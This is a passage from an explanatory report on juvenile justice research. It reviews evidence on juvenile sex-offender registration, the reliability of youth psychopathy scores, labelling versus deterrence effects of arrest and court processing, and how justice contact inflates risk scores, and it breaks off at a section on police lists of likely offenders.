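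According to the Department of Justice's *Registration and Notification of Juveniles Who Commit Sexual Offenses*, the spread of such measures from adults to juveniles arguably rested on the assumptions that juvenile sexual offending is common, that the young people involved resemble adult offenders and one another, and that they are hard to treat and likely to reoffend. Measured reoffending rates contradict the last assumption.

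A better case for registration is that a sexual offence can do such serious harm that a state might accept many false alarms to prevent one, even if it cannot predict accurately who will reoffend. Recorded reoffending rates also miss some offences, and a register gives the police a list of people to check and lets families take precautions. This argument is sound only if registration prevents offences and the burden on those who would never have reoffended is tolerable.

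Even a perfectly enforced register of young people who have committed sexual offences would miss most future sexual offenders. *Sexual offense adjudication and sexual recidivism among juvenile offenders* (Caldwell, 2007) compared 249 young people who had committed sexual offences with 1,780 who had committed only other offences, all released from secure custody. Over five years, 6.8% of the first group and 5.7% of the second had a new sexual charge, a difference that could be due to chance. Because the second group was much larger, it accounted for 85% of the new sexual offences. A past sexual offence was therefore a poor way to identify which people leaving those institutions were most likely to commit one later. Both groups had been in custody, so the comparison does not show whether the first group was riskier than ordinary teenagers.

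Elizabeth Letourneau of Johns Hopkins University has led much of the research on how sex offender registration affects young people. In South Carolina, she and her colleagues compared boys who had to register with boys who did not, and found no sign that registration reduced sexual reoffending.

Because sexual reoffending is rare, it is also hard to tell whether registration reduces it. Suppose registration halved reoffending from 3% to 1.5%. A study would need about 1,500 registered and 1,500 unregistered young people to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, so studies with a few hundred could easily miss a real benefit. Even with that benefit, registering 1,000 young people would stop only 15 of them from reoffending.

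The harms of registration are easier to measure because they are more common. A survey of 251 boys in treatment for harmful sexual behavior included 73 who were or had been on a register. The registered boys reported worse mental health, more trouble with peers and more severe suicidal thoughts, and they were more likely to have attempted suicide in the past 30 days. They were also five times as likely to say that an adult had approached them for sex in the past year. However, they reported more social support, perhaps because their families had come together to help them. The survey cannot prove that registration caused the problems, because the registered boys may have had more serious histories. Even so, the link with sexual approaches by adults is worrying because registration is meant to prevent sexual abuse.

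A 2025 Maryland bill proposed to keep children on the state's juvenile register for longer and to add offences that could put them there. Letourneau testified that the changes would not improve public safety and would put more children at risk of sexual assault and suicide attempts.

The evidence against long registration is stronger than the evidence against registration of any kind. In England and Wales, about 1.4% of the young people were first detected reoffending sexually in each of the first five years, compared with about 0.2% a year over the next thirty. Carpentier and colleagues also cite an American study that compared young people convicted of sexual offences with those convicted of other crimes. Those convicted of sexual offences began with a higher risk of sexual reoffending, but the difference had disappeared by age 18, and by 22 their risk was lower. Most of the monitoring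 under a registration period of several decades therefore happens after the risk has fallen.

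## Scoring teenagers for psychopathy

Keeping a teenager on a register for decades makes sense only if the danger lasts that long. Courts sometimes infer lasting danger from psychopathy, a personality disorder whose signs include callousness, manipulation, lack of remorse and impulsive antisocial behavior. The main tool for scoring it in teenagers is the Psychopathy Checklist: Youth Version (PCL:YV), which Adelle Forth, David Kosson and Robert Hare published in 2003. The PCL:YV is meant to measure a disposition, unlike the SAVRY and the YLS/CMI, but evaluators and courts also use it to predict crime.

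### The checklist and its adult parent

An assessor interviews a young person aged 12 to 18, reads their file and rates 20 items. *Juvenile Psychopathy and Community Treatment Response in Youth Adjudicated for Sexual Offenses* explains that each item gets 0 if it definitely does not apply, 1 if it applies to some extent and 2 if it definitely applies, so totals run from 0 to 40. For research purposes, the developers call a total under 18 low, 18 to 29 medium and 30 or more high.

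Researchers usually sort 18 of the items into four groups called facets, which *Psychopathic Traits in Adult versus Adolescent Males* also uses for the adult checklist.

| Facet | Items |
|---|---|
| Interpersonal (4) | impression management; grandiose sense of self-worth; pathological lying; manipulation for personal gain |
| Affective (4) | lack of remorse; shallow emotions; callousness or lack of empathy; failure to accept responsibility |
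| Lifestyle (5) | stimulation seeking; living off others; lack of goals; impulsivity; irresponsibility |
| Antisocial (5) | poor anger control; early behavior problems; serious criminal behavior; serious violations of conditional release; criminal versatility |
| In no facet (2) | impersonal sexual behavior; unstable relationships |

The adult checklist, Hare's Psychopathy Checklist–Revised (PCL-R), is designed for people with a longer life history than a teenager has. *Adolescent Conduct Disorder and Interpersonal Callousness as Predictors of Psychopathy in Young Adults* (Burke and colleagues, 2007) used it to score men of 18 and 19 who had received treatment at clinics as boys. The raters could not score the item on short-term marriages for 37% of them, or the item on revoked parole or probation for 57.5%. For the youth version, the developers replaced the marriage item with one on unstable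 relationships, reworded several others and told assessors to look at school, family and friends instead of work and marriage.

### Traits that come with the age

In 2002, before the checklist was published, Seagrave and Grisso warned that such a tool could mistake temporary features of adolescence for a personality disorder. Many teenagers are impulsive, crave excitement, have no long-term goals and think mainly about themselves. Hart, Watt and Vincent raised the same concern in a commentary that year.

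Immaturity alone is unlikely to put a teenager in the high band, which starts at 30 points. Full marks on all five lifestyle items give 10 points. Full marks for impression management, grandiosity, poor anger control, unstable relationships and failure to accept responsibility bring the total to 20, which is in the medium band. But the four antisocial items other than anger control are worth another 8 points, so an immature teenager with a long record could reach 28. Full marks on one more item, such as lying, would bring the total to 30, without any points for callousness, shallow emotions or lack of remorse.

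The checklist's developers reply that assessors compare a teenager with others of the same age and score a trait only if it is marked, lasting and present in several parts of the teenager's life. Pupils in ordinary schools also score far lower than young people in custody. This is fair evidence that the checklist measures more than typical teenage behavior, although the items on antisocial behavior would produce some of the gap even if the two groups had similar personalities.

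The cut-off of 30 also doesn't mark a natural boundary between psychopathic teenagers and others. Murrie, Marcus and colleagues (2007), in *Youth With Psychopathy Features Are Not a Discrete Class*, tested whether high scorers form a distinct type and found that the traits lie on a continuum. A court that treats 30 differently from 29 is therefore relying on a convention.

### How many high scorers stay high

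If the checklist measures a lasting disposition, a teenager's score should be as stable over time as an adult's. Cauffman, Skeem and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Comparing the Stability of Psychopathy Scores in Adolescents Versus Adults*. They assessed 202 adolescent offenders, aged 15.8 on average, and 134 adult offenders, aged 27.5 on average, then reassessed them two years later. The correlation between the first and second scores was 0.71 for the adults and 0.33 for the adolescents.

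Rater error explains little of the adolescents' instability. When two people rated the same PCL-R interviews in the study by Burke and colleagues, their agreement was about 0.91, and dividing 0.33 by 0.91 to correct for rater error raises it only to 0.36. A second interviewer meeting the teenager on another day would probably agree less, but the adults' scores were subject to that source of error too.

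A longer study supports the same conclusion. Lynam, Caspi and colleagues (2007) compared mothers' ratings of psychopathic traits in Pittsburgh boys at 13 with interviewers' scores for the same people at 24, on a short form of the adult checklist. The correlation was 0.31. The change of tool and rater must have lowered it, so it probably understates how stable the boys' personalities were.

Hachtel, Jenkel and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term stability of self-reported psychopathic traits in former at-risk adolescents*, analyzed 143 people in Switzerland who had filled in the Youth Psychopathic Traits Inventory (YPI), a 50-item self-report questionnaire, while living in welfare or juvenile justice institutions, and again ten years later, at about age 26. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.46.

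If scores follow bell curves at both times, a correlation can be converted into the share of high scorers who remain high. The table gives this share for cut-offs that flag the top fifth and the top tenth of the group each time.

| Group | Gap | Correlation | Top fifth, still there | Top tenth, still there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult offenders | 2 years | 0.71 | 57% | 48% |
| Adolescent offenders | 2 years | 0.33 | 35% | 23% |
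| Pittsburgh boys | 11 years | 0.31 | 34% | 22% |
| Young people in Swiss institutions | 10 years | 0.46 | 41% | 30% |

By chance alone, 20% of the adolescent offenders in the top fifth and 10% of those in the top tenth would still be there two years later. So a high score is informative, but about two in three of those in the top fifth would have dropped out of it by then.

These figures are about rank, but a fixed cut-off of 30 applies to the raw score. In the Swiss group, the average YPI score fell from 11.35 to 10.35, and the spread narrowed from 2.25 to 1.70. Under the same bell-curve model, only about 12% of the teenagers in the top fifth would still be above the raw score that first put them there ten years later.

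Hachtel and colleagues found that most people's scores did not clearly change. Scores fell by more than measurement error would explain for 34% of the group and rose by more than that for 8%. They estimated this error from how consistently people answered the items in a single sitting. Answers usually vary more from one day to another, so this method may count some ordinary fluctuation as change. The researchers also reached only 203 of the 511 people who had agreed to a follow-up, and those they could not find may have been doing worse.

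Scores on the same questionnaire look much steadier over short periods. In *Stability of self-reported psychopathic traits in at-risk adolescents*, an earlier report on 162 young people from the Swiss project, the average score did not change over 11 months. About 70% showed no reliable change, 15% improved and 15% got worse. Lynam, Charnigo and colleagues (2009) found juvenile psychopathy fairly stable between the ages of 7 and 17, with little change in the average score, and concluded that worries about large changes may be overstated. Their data stop at 17, but psychosocial maturity keeps growing into the mid-twenties, and a judge considering a long sentence needs to know about those years.

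The antisocial side of psychopathy seems to persist into adulthood more than the rest. In Pittsburgh, scores at 13 predicted the antisocial and irresponsible side of adult psychopathy better than the interpersonal and emotional side. Burke and colleagues found something similar when teachers rated boys on traits such as manipulating others and lacking guilt. Those ratings still predicted the antisocial side of adult psychopathy after adjusting for the callous side, but they didn't predict the callous side after adjusting for the antisocial side. In Switzerland the ten-year correlation was 0.56 for impulsive and irresponsible traits, 0.39 for callous and unemotional ones and 0.31 for grandiose and manipulative ones. Other research has found callous traits more stable, so the order is not settled. But if these three studies are right, a criminal record and a measure of impulsivity would already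 capture most of what carries over from adolescence.

### What a high score predicts, and for whom

A psychopathy score can be useful for a short-term forecast even if it later changes. Edens, Campbell and Weir (2007) pooled 21 samples of young offenders and found that scores on the psychopathy checklists correlated at 0.24 with reoffending of any kind and 0.25 with violent reoffending. A correlation of 0.25 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.65, in the same range as the SAVRY and the YLS/CMI. The correlation with sexual reoffending was only 0.07, but that estimate came from just four results.

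The checklist works less well for some groups. In the same meta-analysis, the effects for girls were smaller and mostly indistinguishable from zero, and scores predicted violence by boys less well in ethnically mixed samples. A 2005 study by Odgers, Reppucci and Moretti followed 125 girls from custody and found that PCL:YV scores did not predict new offences, but having been a victim of abuse or violence did. A girl's apparent callousness may sometimes be a response to mistreatment. Too few studies have followed girls to establish whether the checklist can predict their offending, so evaluators have little basis for using it that way.

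Long-term evidence is mixed. In 2004 Gretton, Hare and Catchpole reported a ten-year follow-up of 157 boys whom courts had sent for assessment. Boys with high scores were more likely to commit a violent offence and did so sooner, even after the researchers allowed for earlier offending and conduct disorder. Hare created the adult checklist, so an independent replication would be useful. Lynam, Miller and colleagues (2009), in *Psychopathy in Adolescence Predicts Official Reports of Offending in Adulthood*, found that psychopathy scores at 13 accounted for 6 to 7% of the variation in arrests and convictions between 18 and 26. The link is real, with a correlation of about 0.25, but it leaves more than 90% of the variation unexplained.

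Psychopathy scores also depend on the instrument, so a boy who looks psychopathic on one may not on another. In 2009, Cauffman, Kimonis and colleagues compared an interview, a self-report and a personality profile in 1,170 boys from the Pathways study and found that the three agreed only modestly.

### What readers do with the word "psychopath"

Psychologists test how a diagnosis or a description of personality affects people's reactions to a defendant by giving them fictional case files that differ only in that detail. Murrie, Cornell and McCoy distinguished three possible effects in 2005. In a general labelling effect, readers treat a teenager with any diagnosis more harshly than one without. In a specific labelling effect, they react more strongly to psychopathy than to another diagnosis. In a criterion effect, they respond to a description of psychopathic traits even when the file contains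 no diagnosis.

The best-controlled test on judges found almost no effect of the label itself. Researchers gave each of 326 American judges, a national sample, one of 12 versions of a teenager's psychological evaluation. The versions varied the teenager's antisocial history (minimal or substantial), personality traits (psychopathic or not) and diagnosis (psychopathy, conduct disorder or none). Conduct disorder is the usual diagnosis for a child who repeatedly attacks people, steals, destroys property or seriously breaks rules. A substantial history affected six of the judges' nine decisions and ratings, by 0.33 to 1.27 standard deviations. Psychopathic traits affected fewer, and neither diagnosis made the judges harsher. But with roughly 90 judges per diagnosis, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 0.4 standard deviations or more, so it does not rule out a small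 effect.

Murrie, Cornell and McCoy had used a similar design with 260 juvenile probation officers, who also paid more attention to the teenager's history than to the diagnosis.

Other experiments did find labelling effects. According to *Effects of the "Limited Prosocial Emotions" Specifier for Conduct Disorder* (Prasad and Kimonis, 2018), judges in a 2008 study by Jones and Cauffman saw a teenager with a psychopathy diagnosis as more dangerous than one with no diagnosis and chose harsher outcomes. Forensic clinicians in a 2007 study by Rockett, Murrie and Boccaccini thought a teenager diagnosed with psychopathy was more likely to reoffend violently than one diagnosed with conduct disorder alone. Clinicians write the evaluations that judges read, so if the label raises a clinician's risk estimate, the report already includes the labelling effect.

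Prasad and Kimonis tested 294 American adults eligible for jury service, using a newer diagnosis that describes callous traits without the word "psychopath". The jurors judged an offender with conduct disorder to be more dangerous and less treatable than one with no diagnosis, and recommended a more restrictive sentence. Adding the callous traits to the diagnosis made no further difference. Jurors were more lenient toward a teenager with the full diagnosis than toward one with the same symptoms but no diagnosis, perhaps because a diagnosis makes bad behavior look like a treatable illness. Jurors who thought the teenager was callous wanted a more restrictive sentence, whatever the diagnosis.

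Palo Alto University's *Concerns regarding the potential negative effects of the psychopathy label* summarizes a 2019 meta-analysis of 22 such experiments by Berryessa and Wohlstetter. Compared with no label, the psychopathy label had a moderately strong effect on how dangerous people thought an offender was, but the summary concludes that fears about its effect on punishment may not be justified. Of the dangerousness results, 13 tested the label alone and 21 tested it together with the traits, so part of the effect may come from the description of the traits.

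Dropping the word "psychopath" would solve only part of the problem. An evaluator who writes that a boy is callous, manipulative and without remorse will influence a judge even without using the word. That may be proper if the description is accurate and relevant. But it describes the boy at 15, and readers may assume it will still be true of him at 25.

Experiments with fictional files also leave out most of what happens in a courtroom. In 2010, Viljoen, MacDougall and colleagues examined 111 real American and Canadian cases in which psychopathy had come up as evidence about an adolescent, and found that courts and experts often took it to mean that treatment would be difficult or impossible. The evidence for that inference is poor. In a 2006 Wisconsin study of 141 young offenders with high PCL:YV scores, Caldwell, Skeem and colleagues compared those who had been in an intensive treatment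 program with those who had been in ordinary correctional programs. Those in ordinary programs were more than twice as likely to commit a new violent offence within two years. The researchers did not assign the programs at random, so the treated group may have been less likely to reoffend anyway, but the result is evidence against the idea that such teenagers cannot be helped. A court that withholds treatment because of a high score could make further violence more likely.

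### How manuals and diagnostic systems handle the term

The PCL:YV's developers tell users not to label a young person a psychopath, and intend the low, medium and high bands for research. The MacArthur Foundation also urges caution with the label in a brief for courts, where judges face pressure to send juveniles to adult court. *Psychopathic personality in young people* (Dolan, 2004) concluded that the available tools had reasonable validity but could not yet be recommended for routine use in clinics and criminal justice.

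Psychopathy is not a diagnosis at any age in the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's manual. The nearest adult diagnosis, antisocial personality disorder, cannot be given before 18. Since 2013, however, clinicians have been able to add "with limited prosocial emotions" to a diagnosis of conduct disorder. The child must have shown at least two of four traits for 12 months or more and across several settings: lack of remorse or guilt, callousness, shallow emotions, and unconcern about performance at school or work. The World Health Organization's ICD-11 has a similar qualifier.

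The new wording avoids the stigma of "psychopath", but it may apply to many more teenagers. Prasad and Kimonis report that about 40% of young people in the justice system have conduct disorder, and that 36 to 55% of those have elevated callous traits. By these figures, 14 to 22% of all young people in the system could be candidates for the qualifier.

Aftermath: Surviving Psychopathy, a foundation for people harmed by psychopaths, takes a position close to the developers' in *Can Children or Adolescents Be Psychopathic?* (November 2025). It describes the PCL:YV and the YPI as reliable and valid ways to identify psychopathic traits, but says that clinicians do not call individual minors psychopathic, partly because the word implies that they cannot change. Some researchers would keep the concept to guide treatment. *Child and Adolescent Psychopathy* (Ribeiro da Silva, 2013) cites Salekin and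 Lynam's argument that the concept should help professionals understand different kinds of young people and plan how to help them.

Unstable scores also do the least harm in treatment planning, because a clinician can rescore a teenager and change the plan. A sentencing report stays in the file, and the score in it has no expiration date. A six-month limit like the J-SOAP-II's would at least stop a court from relying on a psychopathy score recorded years earlier.

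## What a first arrest does to later behavior and later scores

A first arrest, like a psychopathy score, stays in a young person's file, and juvenile risk tools add points for much of what follows. If the arrest also changes how the young person behaves, later scores will partly reflect what the police and courts did. Criminologists have two rival theories about how an arrest changes behavior.

### Labelling and deterrence

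According to labelling theory, the official response to an offence can cause more offending. In 1938 the American historian Frank Tannenbaum described a process he called the "dramatization of evil", in which adults who catch a child misbehaving encourage the behavior they are complaining about by calling the child a delinquent and setting him or her apart. The sociologist Edwin Lemert later distinguished a first offence, which may have many different causes, from the offending that follows once a person has taken on the role of an offender. In the 1960s the sociologist Howard Becker argued that people become deviant when others successfully label them deviant.

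Motz, Barnes and colleagues (2019), in *Does contact with the justice system deter or promote future delinquency?*, describe two ways a label could lead to more offending. It can lead employers and universities to turn away people with records, and parents to keep their own children away from a teenager with a bad reputation. It can also change how teenagers see themselves, so that they come to expect to offend again.

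Deterrence theory, which goes back to Cesare Beccaria and Jeremy Bentham in the eighteenth century, holds that people weigh what they gain from crime against what they suffer for it. It therefore predicts that a first arrest should make a teenager less willing to offend again.

The teenager's behavior may also stay the same. Police, probation officers and teachers may watch known offenders more closely and so detect more of their offenses. Suppose two boys behave alike until police catch one of them. Deterrence theory predicts that the boy who was caught will then offend less than the other, and labelling theory predicts that he will offend more. If he is only being watched more closely, he will offend just as often but be arrested more. Arrest records alone can't separate labelling from closer watching, so the better studies also ask young people what offenses they have committed.

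It is hard to find two comparable boys, because those who end up in court usually had more problems beforehand than those who do not, and would probably have offended more anyway. Researchers call this selection.

### Boys with the same charge, in court or diverted

The Crossroads study first addressed selection through its choice of participants. Cauffman, Beardslee and colleagues (2020), in *Crossroads in juvenile justice*, recruited 1,216 boys aged 13 to 17 who had just been arrested for the first time in Orange County, California; Jefferson Parish, Louisiana; or Philadelphia. Using five years of court records from each site, they included only charges, such as simple assault, theft and vandalism, for which a first-time offender had between a 35% and a 65% chance of going to court. For these charges, officials could easily have decided either way.

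Officials sent 547 of the boys to court, which is called formal processing. These boys appeared before a judge, and the court and the probation department usually supervised them for six to 12 months. Officials diverted the other 669, who spent one to six months under informal supervision with requirements like writing an apology, attending anger management classes or doing community service. The researchers interviewed all the boys regularly for five years, reached at least 85% of them each time, and collected their arrest records.

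The two groups still differed at the start. Boys who went to court had slightly lower IQs, more often faced charges for offences against a person and had spent longer in detention after the arrest. To correct for this, the researchers used 33 facts from the first interview to estimate each boy's chance of going to court. They then weighted each boy by 1 divided by the estimated chance of the outcome he got, court or diversion. A boy who had a 25% chance of going to court and went counts four times (1/0.25), because he also represents similar boys whom officials diverted. One who had an 80% chance and went counts 1.25 times. After weighting, none of the 33 differences was larger than chance could explain.

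| Within five years of the first arrest | Went to court | Diverted |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest | 60% | 43% |
| Time in a locked facility | 28% | 17% |
| High school diploma or equivalent | 71% | 78% |

In any given year, the odds of a new arrest were about 1.6 times as high for boys who had gone to court as for boys who had not. Boys who had gone to court were also less likely to be in school, reported slightly more delinquent friends, found it harder to hold back aggression and saw fewer opportunities for themselves. The two groups did not clearly differ in employment, mental health, impulse control or callousness. Court processing was not linked to a better result on any outcome.

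The results for behavior are much weaker than those for arrests. Boys who had gone to court had about 1.2 times the odds of reporting any violence in a given year, but they reported only about 9% more types of offences, a difference that could be due to chance. Nine of the 19 outcomes tested favored the diverted boys by more than the usual margin of error. Chance alone would produce about one such result, so it doesn't explain all nine. But after a strict correction for 19 tests, only the results for new arrests and time locked up would remain. Much of the harm may therefore come from closer watching and from courts treating a boy with a record more severely the next time.

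The results by race also suggest a gap between records and behavior. Police re-arrested 53% of both the Black and the Hispanic boys and 36% of the white boys, although the three groups reported similar offending. Going to court seemed to do about the same harm in each group and at each age from 13 to 17. But the sample included only about 180 white boys, so the study could have missed a moderate difference between racial groups.

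Weighting can correct only for what the researchers measured. A probation officer who sends a boy to court may have noticed something in the interview that no questionnaire recorded. The weighting also left some imbalance between the sites. The odds of going to court were 75% lower in Philadelphia than in Orange County before weighting and still 26% lower after it, although the remaining gap was within the margin of error. The study included only boys, and it does not show what would happen if officials diverted boys accused of serious violence, whom they nearly always send to court.

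Emily Robertson and colleagues also followed these boys for three years to test whether court affects some of them more than others, according to an online summary by the Association for Child and Adolescent Mental Health. Boys with high levels of callous-unemotional traits offended more, regardless of how officials had handled their cases. Court processing was more strongly linked to later antisocial behavior among boys with low levels, who are the large majority. Similarly, in the Pathways study, time in institutions was linked to more offending only in the group that offended least. Court may therefore do the most harm to the boys who were already least likely to reoffend.

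### Boys whom the police never caught

Crossroads compared two responses to an arrest. *Under the Radar or Under Arrest*, by Beardslee, Miltimore and colleagues, compared arrest with no arrest. It used 532 arrested boys from the Crossroads site in California and 99 boys who had not been arrested but admitted to similar offences in the past year. The researchers found the boys without arrests through friends of the arrested boys and through flyers in schools and coffee shops. They weighted the two groups to make them more alike on 24 measures and interviewed everyone again after six months.

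The table groups the arrested boys by how officials handled their cases, from mildest to most severe. "Sanction and dismiss" could mean an apology letter and as little as four weeks of supervision, while adjudication is the juvenile court's equivalent of a conviction. The theft and violence percentages are estimates of the share of boys who reported at least one offence in the previous six months.

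| Response | Boys | Theft or property offence, first interview → second | Violence, first interview → second | New arrest in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No arrest | 99 | 54% → 42% | 44% → 37% | 0% |
| Sanction and dismiss | 109 | 51% → 23% | 47% → 30% | 14% |
| Diversion | 163 | 49% → 33% | 46% → 36% | 19% |
| Court-ordered probation | 172 | 46% → 42% | 39% → 38% | 28% |
| Adjudication | 88 | 38% → 39% | 33% → 53% | 23% |

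The results give some support to each theory. Boys who received the mildest response later committed less theft and property crime than boys the police had never caught, as deterrence theory predicts. Violence rose among the adjudicated boys, as labelling theory predicts, and they ended up more violent than the other arrested boys. The difference in violence between the adjudicated boys and the boys with no arrest (53% against 37%) could be due to chance.

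Part of the drop in offending after a mild response would probably have happened anyway. The first interview covered a six-month period that, for most of the arrested boys, included the offence that led to the arrest, so their offending was bound to look higher then than later. But this applies to all four arrested groups, so it does not explain why the adjudicated boys did worse than the others. Unmeasured selection might explain that, if judges reserve adjudication for boys whose behavior is already getting worse.

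In six months, police arrested 114 of the boys who already had an arrest, about 22%, and none of the boys who did not. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how much offending each boy reported in the same period. One explanation is that police watched the previously arrested boys more closely. Another is that a boy who has broken the law repeatedly without an arrest is probably good at not getting caught, or lives where the police seldom go, and none of the 24 measures covers either.

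### Twins with different records

Motz and colleagues tried to remove unmeasured differences by comparing twins. Twins who grow up together share a family and a neighborhood, and identical twins also share their genes. The analysis included 1,903 same-sex twins born in England and Wales in 1994 and 1995. At 18, they were asked about 13 kinds of misbehavior, from lying and truancy to robbery, and reported engaging in about two on average over the past year.

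The researchers looked at three kinds of contact with the justice system: a night in police custody, jail or prison; a caution or conviction before age 17, taken from police records; and an anti-social behaviour order, or ASBO. ASBOs, which Britain no longer uses, were civil orders that let a community have someone officially named as a nuisance without a criminal conviction.

| Contact | People | Extra kinds of misbehavior, compared with everyone else | Compared with own twin, adjusted | Compared with identical twin, adjusted | Identical pairs in which only one twin had the contact |
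|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Night in custody | 101 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 26 |
| ASBO | 27 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 6 |
| Caution or conviction | 136 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 29 |

Motz and colleagues conclude that the results support labelling theory. All the differences are in the direction it predicts, and the largest is for ASBOs, which were close to a pure label, but that estimate depends on six pairs of identical twins. The interviewers also asked whether twins had ever been in custody or received an ASBO, so some of these events may have happened during the year the twins were describing. A twin who offended heavily at 17 might have spent a night in custody because of it.

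The analysis based on police records avoids this problem because the records are dated, but its result is the weakest. Comparing twins removes about 70% of the raw difference. Among identical twins, the remaining difference is 0.7 kinds of misbehavior, with a margin of error from slightly below zero to 1.5. Even this may overstate the effect. The researchers adjusted for each twin's delinquency at 12, but if one twin started spending time with delinquent friends at 14, that could explain both the caution at 15 and the misbehavior at 18.

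Other studies have found no effect. Motz and colleagues cite an American twin study by Nedelec and Silver in which police stops and arrests were not linked to adult offending at least six years later. They also cite an early study by Smith and Paternoster in which an apparent labelling effect disappeared after the researchers corrected for selection. Huizinga and Henry reviewed this research and concluded that arrests and sanctions either make little difference or increase delinquency.

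### What the trials show

Assigning young people at random to court or diversion removes selection effects. Cauffman and colleagues cite a 2010 review by Petrosino and others of 29 such experiments. The review found no evidence that formal processing reduces reoffending, and the results leaned toward an increase. About three-quarters of the diversion studies were published before 1990, and juvenile justice has changed since. But Crossroads, which has more recent data but no random assignment, agrees with these trials. This agreement is the best reason to believe that sending a boy to court for a moderate first offence does not make him less likely to offend again.

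The size of any harm is much less certain. In a 20-year study of boys from low-income families in Montreal, juvenile justice intervention was associated with a sevenfold increase in the likelihood of adult crime, even after adjustment for self-reported delinquency. Part of that increase probably reflects existing differences between the boys that the adjustment missed, since the gap between youths sent to court and those diverted was far smaller in Crossroads.

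Contact with the justice system can also help if it leads to a useful program. *The 40-year debate* (Pappas and Dent, 2021) combined 48 reviews of programs for young offenders, including diversion, and found an average correlation of −0.09 between taking part and reoffending. If half of the young people outside a program reoffended, about 41% of those in one would. The reviews disagree, and Pappas and Dent warn that the weaker ones may exaggerate the benefits. Still, an agency choosing between court and diversion also has to decide what to offer the teenagers it diverts.

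### What an arrest does to the risk factors

Prins (2019), in *Criminogenic or Criminalized?*, asked whether arrests change the things that risk tools measure. The data covered 503 boys from Pittsburgh public schools whom researchers had followed since the late 1980s, starting before their first arrest. From age 7 to 28, interviewers asked them what they thought of stealing, vandalism, fighting and drug selling, how often they did these things and how many of their friends did (Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health, *What Do Criminal Justice Risk Assessments Actually Assess?*).

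These factors also cause arrests. A boy with delinquent friends is more likely to be arrested, and after the arrest he may have more delinquent friends, so an ordinary regression can't separate cause from effect. Prins used two methods to deal with this. A marginal structural model reweights the boys at every interview by how likely an arrest was, given their history up to then. Crossroads weighted its boys in a similar way, but only once. A fixed-effects model compares each boy with himself at other times, which rules out anything about him that never changes as an explanation, even if nobody measured it.

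Both arrests and convictions led to more antisocial attitudes, behavior and friends. However, the fixed-effects model cannot rule out the influence of other things that change over time. A boy who joins a gang at 15 may make delinquent friends and be arrested in the same year, and the model would attribute some of the change in friends to the arrest. The boys grew up in the 1980s and 1990s, when police arrested teenagers far more often than they do now, so an arrest may mean something different to a boy today.

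Palo Alto University's *Criminogenic Risk Assessment*, a summary of the paper, reports that arrests had a larger effect than convictions. This fits poorly with labelling theory, which implies that the harm grows as a person goes deeper into the system. Prins suggests that an arrest is a more visceral experience, and that convictions are a less precise measure because one arrest can lead to several convictions or none.

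Prins is mainly concerned about the spread of risk tools from probation, where developers tested them, to policing, pretrial decisions and sentencing. In the Pittsburgh data, the strongest predictors of a first arrest were marijuana use, race and alcohol use, though their margins of error overlapped with those of other factors. If part of the risk that a tool measures in convicted teenagers comes from the conviction itself, the tool's probabilities may not be accurate for teenagers who have never had contact with the police.

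### How one case raises the next score

On the YLS/CMI, for example, there is some evidence that an arrest or a court case raises the score in five of the eight areas.

| Area | Items that could go up | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Offences | earlier probation; earlier custody; failures to comply with court orders | the court's own decisions produce these |
| School or work | truancy; low achievement | Crossroads: court went with lower enrolment and fewer diplomas |
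| Friends | delinquent acquaintances; delinquent friends | Crossroads and Prins |
| Personality and behavior | physical aggression; poor tolerance of frustration | Crossroads: less ability to hold back aggression, but no clear rise in physical aggression |
| Attitudes | antisocial attitudes | Prins |

For example, a 14-year-old might score 7, a low risk, after a first arrest. The court puts him on probation. He breaks the conditions twice, starts skipping school and befriends someone on the program who is also in trouble. When the police next arrest him, the assessor ticks earlier probation, failures to comply, truancy, a delinquent acquaintance and a delinquent friend. These five items raise his score to 12, a moderate risk. His officer now has grounds to supervise him more closely, and so may notice more violations.

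Most boys would not be affected this much. In Crossroads, the difference in delinquent friends was 0.07 points on a five-point scale, and going to court kept about seven boys in 100 from getting a diploma. But a term of probation adds a point to the offence items whether or not the boy has changed. So the feedback loop probably works mainly through his record.

The loop also affects validation. Suppose a court scores 2,000 boys by tossing a coin, sends the 1,000 "high risk" boys to court and diverts the rest. If going to court causes the whole difference that Crossroads found, 600 of the high-risk boys and 430 of the others would have a new arrest within five years. Comparing the scores with the arrests would give an AUC of 0.59, although the scores contained no information about the boys. If going to court causes half of the difference, the AUC would be 0.54. Several real tools have AUCs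 between 0.60 and 0.70, so even a modest effect of this kind could account for a noticeable part of their apparent accuracy wherever officials act on the scores.

A risk score can be correct without explaining why a child is at risk. If probation has made a boy more likely to reoffend, his score should be higher, and an officer deciding how to help him needs to know that. But the higher score is a poor justification for a harsher response, since an earlier response of that kind may have helped raise it.

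### Letting a record lapse

One way to weaken the loop is to stop counting a childhood record after some time. On November 12, 2026, the British government opened a consultation on doing this for the criminal record checks that employers and others use. Many of the current disclosure rules treat children's offences the same as adults', according to the Ministry of Justice's *New proposals to stop childhood crimes closing doors for life* (2026). A person convicted of robbery at 16 who never offends again can still lose out on jobs years later. Penelope Gibbs, director of the campaign group Transform Justice, says that a child who receives a community sentence at 12 often still has to disclose it 30 years later.

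The proposals would end lifelong disclosure for some childhood convictions, stop disclosure of cases settled out of court, and reduce or end disclosure of convictions that led to a fine. They would exclude serious violent and sexual offences, which is understandable given the harm these offences do. But this leaves out many of the people most harmed by their records, including some adolescents convicted of sexual offences. Few adolescents convicted of a sexual offence have a second one on record.

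The ministry argues that jobs keep people out of trouble, noting that people who find work after prison are far less likely to reoffend. Selection is a problem here too, because those who find work may have been less likely to reoffend from the start. Crossroads found no clear effect of court on employment in the first five years, but the boys were only about 20 on average by then, and a record may matter more once they apply for jobs that require a background check.

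The timing of new arrests is a better argument. About half of the Crossroads boys had a new arrest within five years, and 77% of those boys had it in the first two. So roughly 39% of all the boys had a new arrest in the first two years, but only about 19% of the others had one in the next three. An old record followed by two years without an arrest is a much weaker sign of future arrest than a new record.

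The British proposals concern disclosure, so an assessor with access to the justice file could still count an old conviction. Developers of a risk tool could apply the same principle by removing the points for earlier offences and probation after a set period without a new arrest. They could test the change on past cases to show an agency how much accuracy, if any, it would lose.

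## Police lists of likely young offenders in Florida and London

Juvenile courts score young people who already face a charge, but some police forces have used old records to pick out people they expect to offend, then sent officers to find them. The sheriff of Pasco County, Florida, and London's Metropolitan Police both did this for years and later admitted that they had broken the law.

### Pasco County's list of schoolchildren

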